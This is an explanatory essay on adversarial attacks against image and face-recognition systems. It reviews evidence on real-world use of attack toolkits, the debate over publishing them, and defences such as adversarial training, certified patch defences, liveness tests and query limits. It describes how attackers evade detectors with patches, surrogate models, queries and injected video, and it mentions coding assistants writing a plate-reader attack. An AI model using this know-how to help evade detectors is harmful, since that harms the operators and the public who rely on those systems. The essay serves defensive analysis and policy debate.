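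A reader could easily conclude that criminals have used CleverHans, ART or Foolbox in a real attack. The cases behind the label don't support this. PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, a page on a separate site that republishes ATLAS data, lists three:

- In the Shanghai fraud, the software was the app that animated the photographs.
- In 2020, somebody uploaded many altered copies of one piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. They had made the copies with a program that rewrites other programs. Some antivirus companies began to label the files as ransomware, even though most of the copies wouldn't run.
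- In 2023, a security researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and employees of the real companies asked to join. He could then have replaced the models they uploaded. This was a test, not a crime.

None of the three entries mentions any of the named libraries. The label "realized" is still correct, because MITRE's description of the technique also covers tools not designed for attacking AI, and criminals have certainly used those. But because the technique is so broad, the label doesn't show whether attackers have used CleverHans, ART or Foolbox.

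ATLAS's narrower techniques are more informative. In the data from November 2025, there are separate entries for the main ways of making an adversarial example:

| Way of making the adversarial example | Level of evidence |
|---|---|
| Computing it with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Computing it by querying the model | Demonstrated |
| Computing it on a surrogate and transferring it | Demonstrated |
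| Changing the input by hand | Realized |

The toolkits automate the first three, and MITRE had recorded no real incident for any of them. It had seen criminals use only the one that doesn't require a toolkit.

The case studies show the same division. ATLAS labels each one as an "incident" or an "exercise", and of its first 18 cases, 12 are exercises. These include every case in the group whose description mentions computing an attack from a model's internals. The people responsible were security staff at Microsoft and Kaspersky, and MITRE's own team, which used a printed patch to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another. The other six are incidents:

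| Incident | Who was responsible | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Users of the forum 4chan | Abusive messages, which the chatbot learned to repeat |
| Shanghai tax fraud | Two fraudsters | Animated photographs and altered phones |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | A program that rewrites other programs |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Security researchers | An account that a server error let anyone create |
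| California benefits fraud, 2020–21 | One fraudster | Wigs and fake licences |
| PyTorch, 2022 | Unknown | Malicious software with the same name as a genuine component |

The Clearview case counts as an incident only because the company had actually left its code exposed. The PyTorch case was an ordinary software supply-chain attack that happened to affect people who build AI. In the other four incidents, someone set out to make an AI system behave wrongly, and none of these attacks required computing a model's gradients.

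*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that, since those early cases, one project has added more than 45 techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. Much of the new material concerns language models and AI agents. The levels in the table date from late 2025, and a later update may have raised one of the three computed methods to "realized".

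### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

The pattern in ATLAS fits an earlier argument by researchers and security staff from several companies. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

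The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined three cases for which they had better data than the public has.

Facebook's spam filter has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers block bulk attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which only a few events reach. The result is also not immediate, so a spammer may never find out which layer caught a message, or even that machine learning was involved.

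If each of the four layers stops half of the messages that reach it, one message in 16 gets through. A perfect adversarial example against the last layer would raise this to only one in eight, because the other three layers would still stop the rest. Most published attacks are designed for a single model, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would work against a system like this.

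Phishing pages imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a commercial phishing detector that uses deep learning to compare how pages look. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. It was uncertain about the vast majority only because they were unlike anything in its training data. From the rest, the researchers studied 100 pages that seemed deliberately designed to evade detection.

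The tactics were crude. According to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which republishes the ATLAS entry for this case, the most common was changing the style of the company's name, with 25 occurrences. Blurring the logo had 23 and cropping it had 20. The counts for all the tactics total 147, so some pages combined several. The changes fooled the model that compares pages, but other parts of the system still identified the pages as phishing.

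In 2021, contestants in the MLSEC challenge had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible and without seeing its internals. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing pages.

Apruzzese and colleagues use the competition to argue that researchers rely on poor measures of the resources an attack requires. A criminal might well prefer 608 quick queries to 320 that take much longer to plan. They reviewed all 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none took account of people's time. Of the 88, 78 considered only deep learning, although working systems such as Facebook's also use simpler models.

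According to a comment quoted in the poster by Apruzzese and colleagues, it costs a criminal business more to build a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious signature than to compute the adversarial examples. If that is right, the free toolkits spare attackers only the smaller expense.

Other criminals had already shown that crude changes to an image can get it past a filter. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Kan Yuan and colleagues studied pornographic adverts that spammers had altered to evade filters on social media. The spammers added visible noise and distortions but left enough of the picture intact to attract customers. These were real adversarial examples in regular criminal use, and the evidence is strong because the researchers collected the images themselves. Many of the toolkits' attacks are designed to keep changes faint, which the spammers had no reason to do.

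*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in computer networks, repeats the argument that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid such detection. It cites Apruzzese for this rather than a new search of the evidence, so it suggests only that some researchers still hold the view.

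### Terrorist and armed groups

The search of the AI Incident Database, which covered attackers of every kind, found no confirmed case up to 2022 of a terrorist or armed group using adversarial examples, with or without a toolkit. This is fairly weak evidence about such groups, because the database depends on public reports and an army that recovered a patterned cover from a vehicle might keep the discovery secret.

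There are practical reasons to expect few attacks on AI systems by non-state actors. An armed group that wants to avoid a military drone can't query the drone's software or buy a copy to practise on, so it would have to design its attack using a surrogate model that it guesses is similar. Smoke, netting and the kind of GPS jamming attributed to Mexican cartels don't require this guesswork. Commercial cameras and drones would be easier targets because a group can buy them to practise on.

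### Attacks that nobody notices

Some attacks may go unrecorded because a successful evasion leaves little trace. A shop whose detector misses a thief in a patterned shirt may later find goods missing without learning why no alarm sounded. Companies that do find out have reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting their reputation and not giving other criminals ideas.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)", and their poster uses the legal term *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is impossible to provide. They want more research on forensics so that investigators could work out how someone made a suspicious input.

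The study's phishing data include only pages about which the detector was uncertain, which favours its conclusion. If an attacker computes the smallest change that fools the model, the resulting page is close to the decision boundary and would probably be in the sample. But if the attacker keeps changing the page until the model is confident that it is harmless, the sample would miss it, because nobody checks those pages by hand. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tactics are common and weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

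Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* argues that most AI security research takes place in laboratories and that defenders know little about what real attackers do. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, set up a network of decoys that looked like poorly protected AI services and recorded the attacks on them, which began almost immediately. Some attackers exploited a software flaw within a day of its publication, and others tried to take over language models to run their own programs at someone else's expense.

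This supports the claim that public records miss many attacks on AI systems, but not that they miss many adversarial examples, because the attacks Zenity describes used ordinary software flaws and badly configured servers. The decoys imitated servers that run language models, so they couldn't have recorded anyone trying to get past a camera or a face check, which is the kind of attack the toolkits automate.

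Better reporting would help with the cases that companies know about but don't publish. MITRE opened a website for sharing AI incidents in September 2024 (MITRE, *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024), but it can't help with attacks that the victim never noticed.

Physical attacks should be somewhat easier to discover than digital ones. A blurred logo could be the work of a person or a program, but a computed patch on a shirt or hat is distinctive, and police who arrest the wearer have the patch itself. A laptop seized in a fraud case could also contain a copy of ART and the files it produced. Prosecutors have described photographs, wigs and altered phones in some detail, so they would probably have mentioned an adversarial patch if it had been part of the evidence. Such patches are therefore unlikely to be common among fraudsters who get caught, but this is weaker evidence about fraudsters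 who don't.

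## Does publishing attack tools help defenders more than attackers?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using ART, CleverHans or Foolbox to fool a camera or a face check. That doesn't settle whether releasing them was wise, since misuse can come later or go unnoticed. It is also unclear how much releasing them has helped defenders.

### The case for openness

The developers' main argument is that nobody can tell whether a defence works without attacking it. Nicolae and colleagues included attacks in ART because they are "required to test defenses". CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, similarly advised developers in a 2020 note on adversarial examples to test their models against known attacks. It named all three libraries as sources. The attacks have to be strong, though, and AttackBench found that ART's version of one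 attack was much weaker than the inventors' own code.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built a programme on this argument. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) paid universities and companies to develop defences and made all the research public. Its manager, Bruce Draper, described this approach as "taking a page from cryptography", where researchers publish their methods and let anyone try to break them (DARPA, 2021).

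In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, Draper himself pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, and he said AI researchers have no equivalent yet. Openness has helped them discard weak defences, but it hasn't given them a general way to tell in advance how strong a defence is.

Shared code also makes results comparable. GARD's test platform, Armory, puts every attack and defence into ART's format so that testers can swap one for another. NIST built a platform called Dioptra for similar reasons. NIST's *Why Dioptra* describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, models and datasets. Ten attacks, ten defences, five models and four datasets make 2,000 combinations, which teams can divide among themselves if their code is interchangeable. Dioptra left its pre-release stage in July 2024,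 after two years of open development, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*.

Advocates of openness add that secrecy would achieve little, because a programmer can rebuild an attack from the paper that describes it. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues studied 28 free tools and found an accompanying paper for 20 of them (*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, 2026).

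AI coding assistants have strengthened this argument. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) had ChatGPT and Claude write all the code for an attack on an open-source number-plate reader. The attack cost less than $100 and, under the best conditions, cut the reader's accuracy by 60%. The assistants also suggested the two main refinements, but both were already well known because researchers had published them. The argument therefore shows that withholding only the code achieves little, but it doesn't show that publishing the methods was harmless.

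### The case for restraint

An attacker can run the code in ART unchanged, just as a security tester does. Publishing an ordinary software flaw tends to lead to a repair, because the maker can correct the code and send out an update. But CERT/CC attributes adversarial examples to the way neural networks learn, and it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommends ordinary protections around the model and adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

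Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explored this difference by asking what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, the identifiers that security teams use to track software flaws. The security hole in ART's Kubeflow component, which has a CVE number, is in one identifiable piece of code, and a new release could remove it. A CVE number for adversarial examples would cover a weakness that many models share and that no single update could remove.

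Even when a defence exists, the people most exposed may never apply it. A city that bought its cameras eight years ago may have nobody who can run a Python library, and the supplier may have stopped updating the software. Draper said in the interview that attackers constantly target old computer systems that lack the latest defences. He hoped AI could avoid this if all developers built on ART, because a new defence could then reach them all quickly.

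This plan depends on people keeping the tools up to date. In January 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues found that only five of the 28 tools had received any code changes in the previous 180 days. They estimate a median of about 3.4 years before a tool goes that long without a change. A lack of updates matters more to a defender, who has to test current models, than to someone attacking an old camera, for whom old code may work well.

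The counts for the 28 tools add up to 585 attacks and 116 defences, and 15 of the tools have no defences at all. The totals overstate the variety, because several tools contain the same attacks. A testing tool needs attacks, so the imbalance isn't a sign of bad intent. But a defender who downloads one of these tools will often learn that a model is weak without getting a way to fix it.

### Weighing a release

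Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to weigh these arguments. They consider only how publishing affects security and leave aside benefits such as scientific progress. In their framework, how much publishing helps attackers depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The same two factors apply to defenders, along with how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it would be to spread.

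In their view, a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. An easy-to-use tool extends this zone to people with less skill. The balance between helping defenders and helping attackers therefore differs for a general toolkit, a ready-made pattern that targets a specific camera, and a packaged program for people who can't code.

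**Would attackers have had the tools anyway?** A skilled attacker could do without much of a toolkit, since the single-step gradient attack is one line of mathematics. A pattern that defeats a specific camera product is harder to make, because it requires either the camera's AI model or long testing on a real unit. A packaged program may use only public methods, but its intended users couldn't have applied them on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group would soon have published the same thing, and want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do.

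An attacker using a toolkit still has to do most of the work, whereas someone who copies a tested pattern only has to print it. But some patterns are too specific to be worth copying. Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed theirs for one vehicle, one number plate and one plate reader, so it would be of little use to another driver. A program that computes a new pattern for each user doesn't have this limit. The Blaze describes a project by the researcher Max Harari that generates patterns for the frame around a number plate. If somebody packaged such software so that any driver could run it, it would reach far more people than the mathematics behind it.

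Defenders learn most from a toolkit, which lets them try many attacks on their own model. A single attack pattern reveals one failure, which the camera's maker could learn about just as well from a private message. A packaged program might let a town without programmers test its own cameras, an advantage over a toolkit, but the town would still depend on the maker to fix any flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that digital systems are generally the easiest to fix on a large scale, while physical systems and social habits are much harder. They cite a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up the master-key system. AI cameras fall in between. A company that runs its detector on its own servers can replace the model for all customers at once, but a city with old stand-alone cameras might have to buy new ones. Neither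 fix is certain to stop the next pattern designed to fool the detector.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion doesn't directly apply to tools for attacking AI systems, because they were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people, such as a cloned voice that persuades an employee to transfer money. That kind of fraud exploits the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can update, whereas an attack on an AI system exploits a weakness in a product, which its maker can at least try to fix.

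By their criteria, a general toolkit probably helps defenders somewhat more than attackers, mainly because an attacker would still have much of the work to do. A tested pattern for a named product probably helps attackers more, at least until the maker responds. A packaged program that scores the user's own model is mostly useful for testing, while one that produces a finished disguise is mostly useful for evasion.

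The arguments above depend on agreement about who the attackers are. The police may see a driver who confuses a plate reader as an attacker, while people who regard mass plate reading as the real harm would see the driver as a defender. Those people would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which side publishing helps more.

### The comparison with Metasploit

Computer security specialists have long had a similar dispute about Metasploit, a free collection of exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into computers). Companies hire penetration testers, who use it to check whether an intruder could get in. Its creator, HD Moore, says in TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* that public exploits have "helped level the playing field against criminals". In Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012), he went further: "The bad guys don't use Metasploit." At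 that time, almost all of its exploits had appeared in real attacks before they were added to Metasploit.

Bejtlich argues in *Security community tools help intruders* that publishing attack tools helps attackers more than defenders. He says most intruders now use publicly released tools, so they don't have to develop their own.

More recent data fit Bejtlich's account better. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts the servers that people use to control computers through such tools. Metasploit accounted for more than 10% of the servers detected, second to Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, which accounted for more than half. Some of these servers may belong to legitimate testers, since the company believes that both testers and attackers use most of the tools.

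Litvak (2020) complained in *Advanced Pasta Threat* that there was very little evidence for either side of the debate, so he compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries and searched for their code in malware. The search covered millions of samples, according to Virus Bulletin's *The OST map*, and found many new links between open tools and known attackers. These links show that attackers reuse public code, but not how many attacks they would have managed without it.

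The history of Metasploit supports critics of open release in one respect. Moore's 2012 statement was either wrong at the time or is now out of date, so the lack of known attacks using ART is weak evidence about the next ten years.

The comparison with software exploits fails in other respects. An exploit is close to a finished attack, and an intruder can usually tell at once whether it worked, whereas a pattern computed with ART still has to work after printing and against an unknown model. A vulnerable company can often install a patch against an exploit, but if the pattern works, there may be no complete repair.

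Moore could also argue that criminals already had most of the exploits. Draper made a similar claim about AI in the interview, that malware makers fooled a company's AI-based detector as early as 2017 and then attacked its customers. Draper's claim is hard to reconcile with NIST's account that the well-known evasions of malware detectors led to no real-world attacks.

Misuse of ART would also be harder to trace. Litvak could find open-source tools in malware because the attackers had copied the tools' code into it, but a shirt printed with a pattern made using ART would contain none of ART's code.

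### Warning, delaying and withholding

Researchers have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. In computer security, they commonly warn a product's maker before publishing. This suits a pattern that fools a specific camera, because the maker can retrain the camera's model before anyone else gets the pattern. It doesn't suit a general method. For example, CERT/CC notified no vendors about adversarial examples, because its note didn't concern any particular product.

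Delaying publication is useful only if defenders can use the extra time. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, holding back the larger versions for months because it feared mass-produced fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy to show that the delay was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often hold back details of software flaws for only about a month. The copy showed that skilled people could get around the delay, but a typical spammer might not have managed it.

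The existing toolkits are already too widespread for a delay, but their maintainers could still wait before adding a new attack.

Selling a tool under licence gives its maker more control over who uses it. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in the two years after Fortra, the tool's owner, began a joint campaign with Microsoft and a health-sector group. Fortra supplied that figure and has an interest in reporting success. Nobody could run such a campaign against copies of ART, because its licence lets anyone copy it.

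Researchers can also publish their results without releasing a working attack. A paper could report how often a pattern hid people from a camera, while the researchers share the pattern itself only with the camera's maker. A city choosing between cameras would still have the results it needs to compare them.

Withholding code also hinders defenders. When Wang and colleagues tested sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars, they had to rebuild all three attacks from the papers, and a mistake in the rebuilding could have made a vulnerable car look safe. Coding assistants make this work easier for both testers and attackers, so withholding code for a published method protects less than it used to. The case is stronger for withholding what an assistant can't work out from the literature, such as a model taken from a commercial camera or a pattern that has already defeated one.

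## What can operators do to make cheap attacks fail?

The operator of a camera or face check can use a model that is harder to fool, or design the rest of the system so that fooling the model achieves less. Researchers have concentrated on the model. Safeguards in the rest of the system are often cheaper, and a model that was harder to fool would not have stopped the frauds committed with wigs and animated photographs.

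### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the model's error. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum searches for the change δ that causes the largest error, as the toolkits' iterated attacks do. The outer minimum searches for weights that keep this worst error small on average. In practice, the software attacks the current model at every training step, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly.

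The classifier with 100 inputs shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. The attack lowered its score by 0.5, enough to stop a photograph that scored 0.4 from matching. Suppose the training sets the 50 least informative weights to zero, so the attacker can lower the score by only 0.25. If the photograph now scores 0.3 before the attack, it still matches afterward. But the classifier no longer uses some weak evidence that helped it on ordinary photographs, so it will probably make more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

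RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures both sides of this trade. It runs every model against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that the scores are comparable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set the results beside those of ordinary models:

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
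| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 of the range | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 of the range | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Robust models have improved since 2017, when the best CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under an iterated attack, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The gap in ordinary accuracy between the best ordinary models and the robust ones is larger than the effect of adversarial training alone, because the best ordinary models also have better designs than many of the robust ones. Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design and found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

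Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that using the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. They predict that more computing power would slowly raise this to a ceiling near 90%, which would take about 3,000 years to reach on 25,000 data-centre processors. People also scored about 90% in their small test, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, but the best models still fall well short of human performance.

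These figures give little evidence of how well a model would withstand a patterned shirt, because RobustBench mainly tests faint changes spread over a whole image, while a printed patch changes a small area as much as the printer allows. Adversarial training also "does not transfer across threat models", according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), so a model hardened against faint changes may still fail against a patch, and an operator worried about patches needs a model trained on them.

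### What a certificate promises

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer on certain images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called it the state of the art for images with a single label.

PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture and checks whether the answer changes. It normally uses 36 square masks, which overlap so that at least one of them fully covers any patch up to a chosen size. The software classifies the picture once under each mask, and if all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it goes back to each mask whose answer differed from the majority, keeps that mask in place, and classifies the picture again with each mask in the set added in turn. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same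 every time. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier recognises a clean stop sign under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then puts a patch on the sign, one mask will cover the whole patch. The picture under that mask is identical to the clean sign under the same mask, so the classifier answers "stop sign", and it still does when any second mask is added. If the classifier gives a wrong answer under a different first mask, the software rejects that answer, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the result back to "stop sign". The software therefore gives the right answer whatever is printed on the patch, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

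On ImageNet, the defended model classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, less than a point below the same model without the defence. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The share fell to 46.1% for a patch covering about 8%, and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter. Each image took about 0.67 seconds, too slow to check every frame of a video. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of images.

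The 62.1% is a share of test images whose correct labels the researchers knew. A camera in use has no such labels, so the software can't certify a new image, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images "in the wild". The main results also assume a single square patch no larger than the defender expected, so they don't cover a shirt printed all over.

PatchCleanser works poorly on road signs because a sign's meaning is in a small area at the centre. When a mask covers the digits, a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of sign images with normally trained classifiers. With one classifier, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. It also slightly lowered one classifier's score on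 patched images, from 76.6% to 74.6%.

They then trained the classifiers on signs partly covered by the same masks, which raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. Without this retraining, an operator who added PatchCleanser to an existing sign reader would have gained almost no certified protection. The defended system's accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The tests used 2,000 images and digital patches, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures may shift.

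Surveillance cameras need detectors rather than classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which uses masking to counter patches that hide objects from a detector. Its certified robustness was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, and it lowered performance on images without patches by about 1%.

Other methods only raise an alarm when a patch may be present, instead of recovering the right answer. This weaker guarantee is easier to meet. The method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certified almost every image that it classified correctly. But an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, which is a serious problem in a driverless car but a minor one where a guard can check the screen.

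### Why so many defences failed

Most published defences have no proof that they work, only tests in which known attacks failed. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of a particular defence, have broken many of these defences. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

Defences often fail because they disrupt the attack's calculation without making the model more robust. Suppose the software rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change usually rounds to the same level as before, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. The adversarial examples still exist, though, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences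 at a leading conference relied on disrupting gradients in ways like this.

Researchers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already been tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Inventors have little incentive to spend months breaking their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues also argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but AI agents have since broken some published defences on their own.

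Patch defences have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 of them against 13 attacks and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them. Those that relied on complex or random models, or on properties that all patches share, held up relatively well.

A buyer should ask a supplier who has attacked the defence, and whether the attackers knew how it worked. A defence that experts have broken may still stop a beginner who runs a toolkit on its default settings, but I wouldn't rely on it in a camera that has to last ten years.

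### Blocking the other steps of an attack

An attacker also has to get a suitable model, deliver the attack and find out whether it worked. An operator can interfere with each of these steps without changing how the model is trained.

**Keeping the model out of reach** forces the attacker to use a surrogate. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attacks always succeeded with full access to the model but worked at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge of it. A camera maker can run the detector on its own servers or encrypt the model file on the camera. Running it on servers requires a reliable connection, and an encrypted file has to be decrypted inside a camera that anyone may be able to buy and take apart. Bill Swearingen, who designs patterned clothing, had a detector that came from a commercial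 camera's firmware.

**Limiting queries.** A query limit hinders black-box attacks that improve by trial and error, because it makes it harder to find out whether an attempt worked. Sharif's group needed an average of 25 to 134 queries per pair of faces to mislead a commercial service. With a limit of ten queries per account, they would have needed 3 to 14 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the service controls who can open an account, and Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card. A service can also return "match" or "no match" without a score, although some attacks need only that answer. Neither measure affects someone who practises on their own camera at home.

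**Updating the model.** Raff and colleagues suggest that even quarterly retraining can limit the useful life of a pattern that took an attacker weeks to make. Niederhut's shirt failed against the next version of the detector it targeted, which is encouraging, but the two versions had different designs. If a model is only retrained on slightly newer data, the pattern may still work. Operators also need to test each update, since it can make the system worse at its ordinary job.

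**Checking over time.** A pattern that has to work from every distance and angle is much harder to make than one that works in a single frame. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm after any single detection, but this multiplies false alarms. A camera that analyses ten frames a second handles 864,000 a day, so a detector that falsely detects a person in one frame in 10,000 would raise about 86 false alarms a day. Requiring several detections in a row removes most of them but also gives a person in a patterned shirt a better chance of getting past.

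**Adding sensors.** A printed pattern has no effect on a sensor that measures heat or depth, so the attacker has to defeat that sensor separately. The protection also depends on how the system combines the sensors. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer from the camera's detector 60% of the time and from a heat sensor 5% of the time, independently. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the wearer gets past 3% of the time. If the system requires both sensors to detect the wearer, which an operator might choose to reduce false alarms, the wearer gets past 62% of the time, slightly more often than with the camera alone. The same issue arises when a drone compares GPS with its inertial sensors.

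Human reviewers can often see what the model missed. Raff and colleagues point out that a printed sticker on a hat may draw attention to someone trying to avoid it. But staff usually look only at alerts, and a person the detector misses doesn't trigger one. To find misses, reviewers have to examine a random sample of the pictures in which the software found nothing. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits for every system, partly because they limit how common attacks can be without anyone noticing. If reviewers check 1,000 random decisions and find no attack, attacks probably affect less than 0.3% of all decisions. This works only for attacks that the reviewers can recognise.

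### Testing for live people and injected video

A face check has to establish both whose face it is and that it belongs to a live person in front of the camera. Some checks try to detect a fake from physical signs, such as the flatness of a screen or the way the face reflects infrared light. Others ask the user to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head. A fixed request gives little protection, since the fraudsters in Shanghai had prepared videos of faces nodding and blinking. An unpredictable request is better, but an attacker using software that swaps faces in real time can still comply with it.

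ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for presentation attacks, defines two main error rates in its third part:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the test accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as fake.

A supplier can lower the share of attacks the test misses (APCER) by making it stricter, or the share of genuine users it rejects (BPCER) by making it more lenient, so one figure means little without the other. A bank that checks 10,000 genuine customers a day with a BPCER of 3% will turn away 300 of them.

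ISO/IEC 30107 requires testers to report the APCER, the share of fakes a product wrongly accepts, separately for each type of fake. Suppose a product stops all of 100 printed photographs, all of 100 screen replays and 40 of 100 masks. It has accepted 20% of the fakes overall but 60% of the masks. Even if a type of mask fails in all of 150 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 2%, because 150 attempts are too few to rule that out. The standard sets out how to test and report but gives no pass mark, so "tested to ISO/IEC 30107" isn't evidence of a good result. Testers also can't try types of mask that nobody has made yet.

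Operators need different defences against injected video. An app can check whether the phone's software has been altered, whether a program has replaced the camera as the video source, and whether the picture carries a cryptographic signature from genuine hardware. It can also flash random colours on the screen and check for their reflection on the user's face. These checks are harder in a web browser, which gives the bank much less control over the device.

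The European specification for testing these defences is CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024. It separates the way an attacker feeds in data, such as a program that imitates a camera, from the false content, such as a deepfake. This helps buyers because a product that is good at recognising deepfakes may still accept a plain recording of the real customer through the same route.

### Does every system need a robust model?

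Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need a robust model, because the safeguards around it reduce the risk for less money. They support this with a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model is right a share A of the time, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust model is less accurate by z but does as well on attacks as on everything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

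z = p × A

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses at most 0.95 points of accuracy. The actual loss is usually larger. With the typical ImageNet figures from Bunzel, an accuracy of 83% and a loss of 8.5 points, about one input in ten would have to be an attack before the robust model was worth using. This calculation leaves out the training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as usual.

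Both assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, because real attacks often fail and robust models do considerably worse when attacked. In those respects the argument is stronger than the formula suggests.

The weak point is the assumption about costs. Raff and colleagues accept that a fraudulent loan may cost a bank far more than an honest mistake. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss of accuracy in their example rises from 0.95 points to about 48. The acceptable loss therefore depends mostly on the cost ratio and the share of attacks, which few operators know. The paper bases its ratings of how likely each type of attack is on its authors' judgement and eight case studies.

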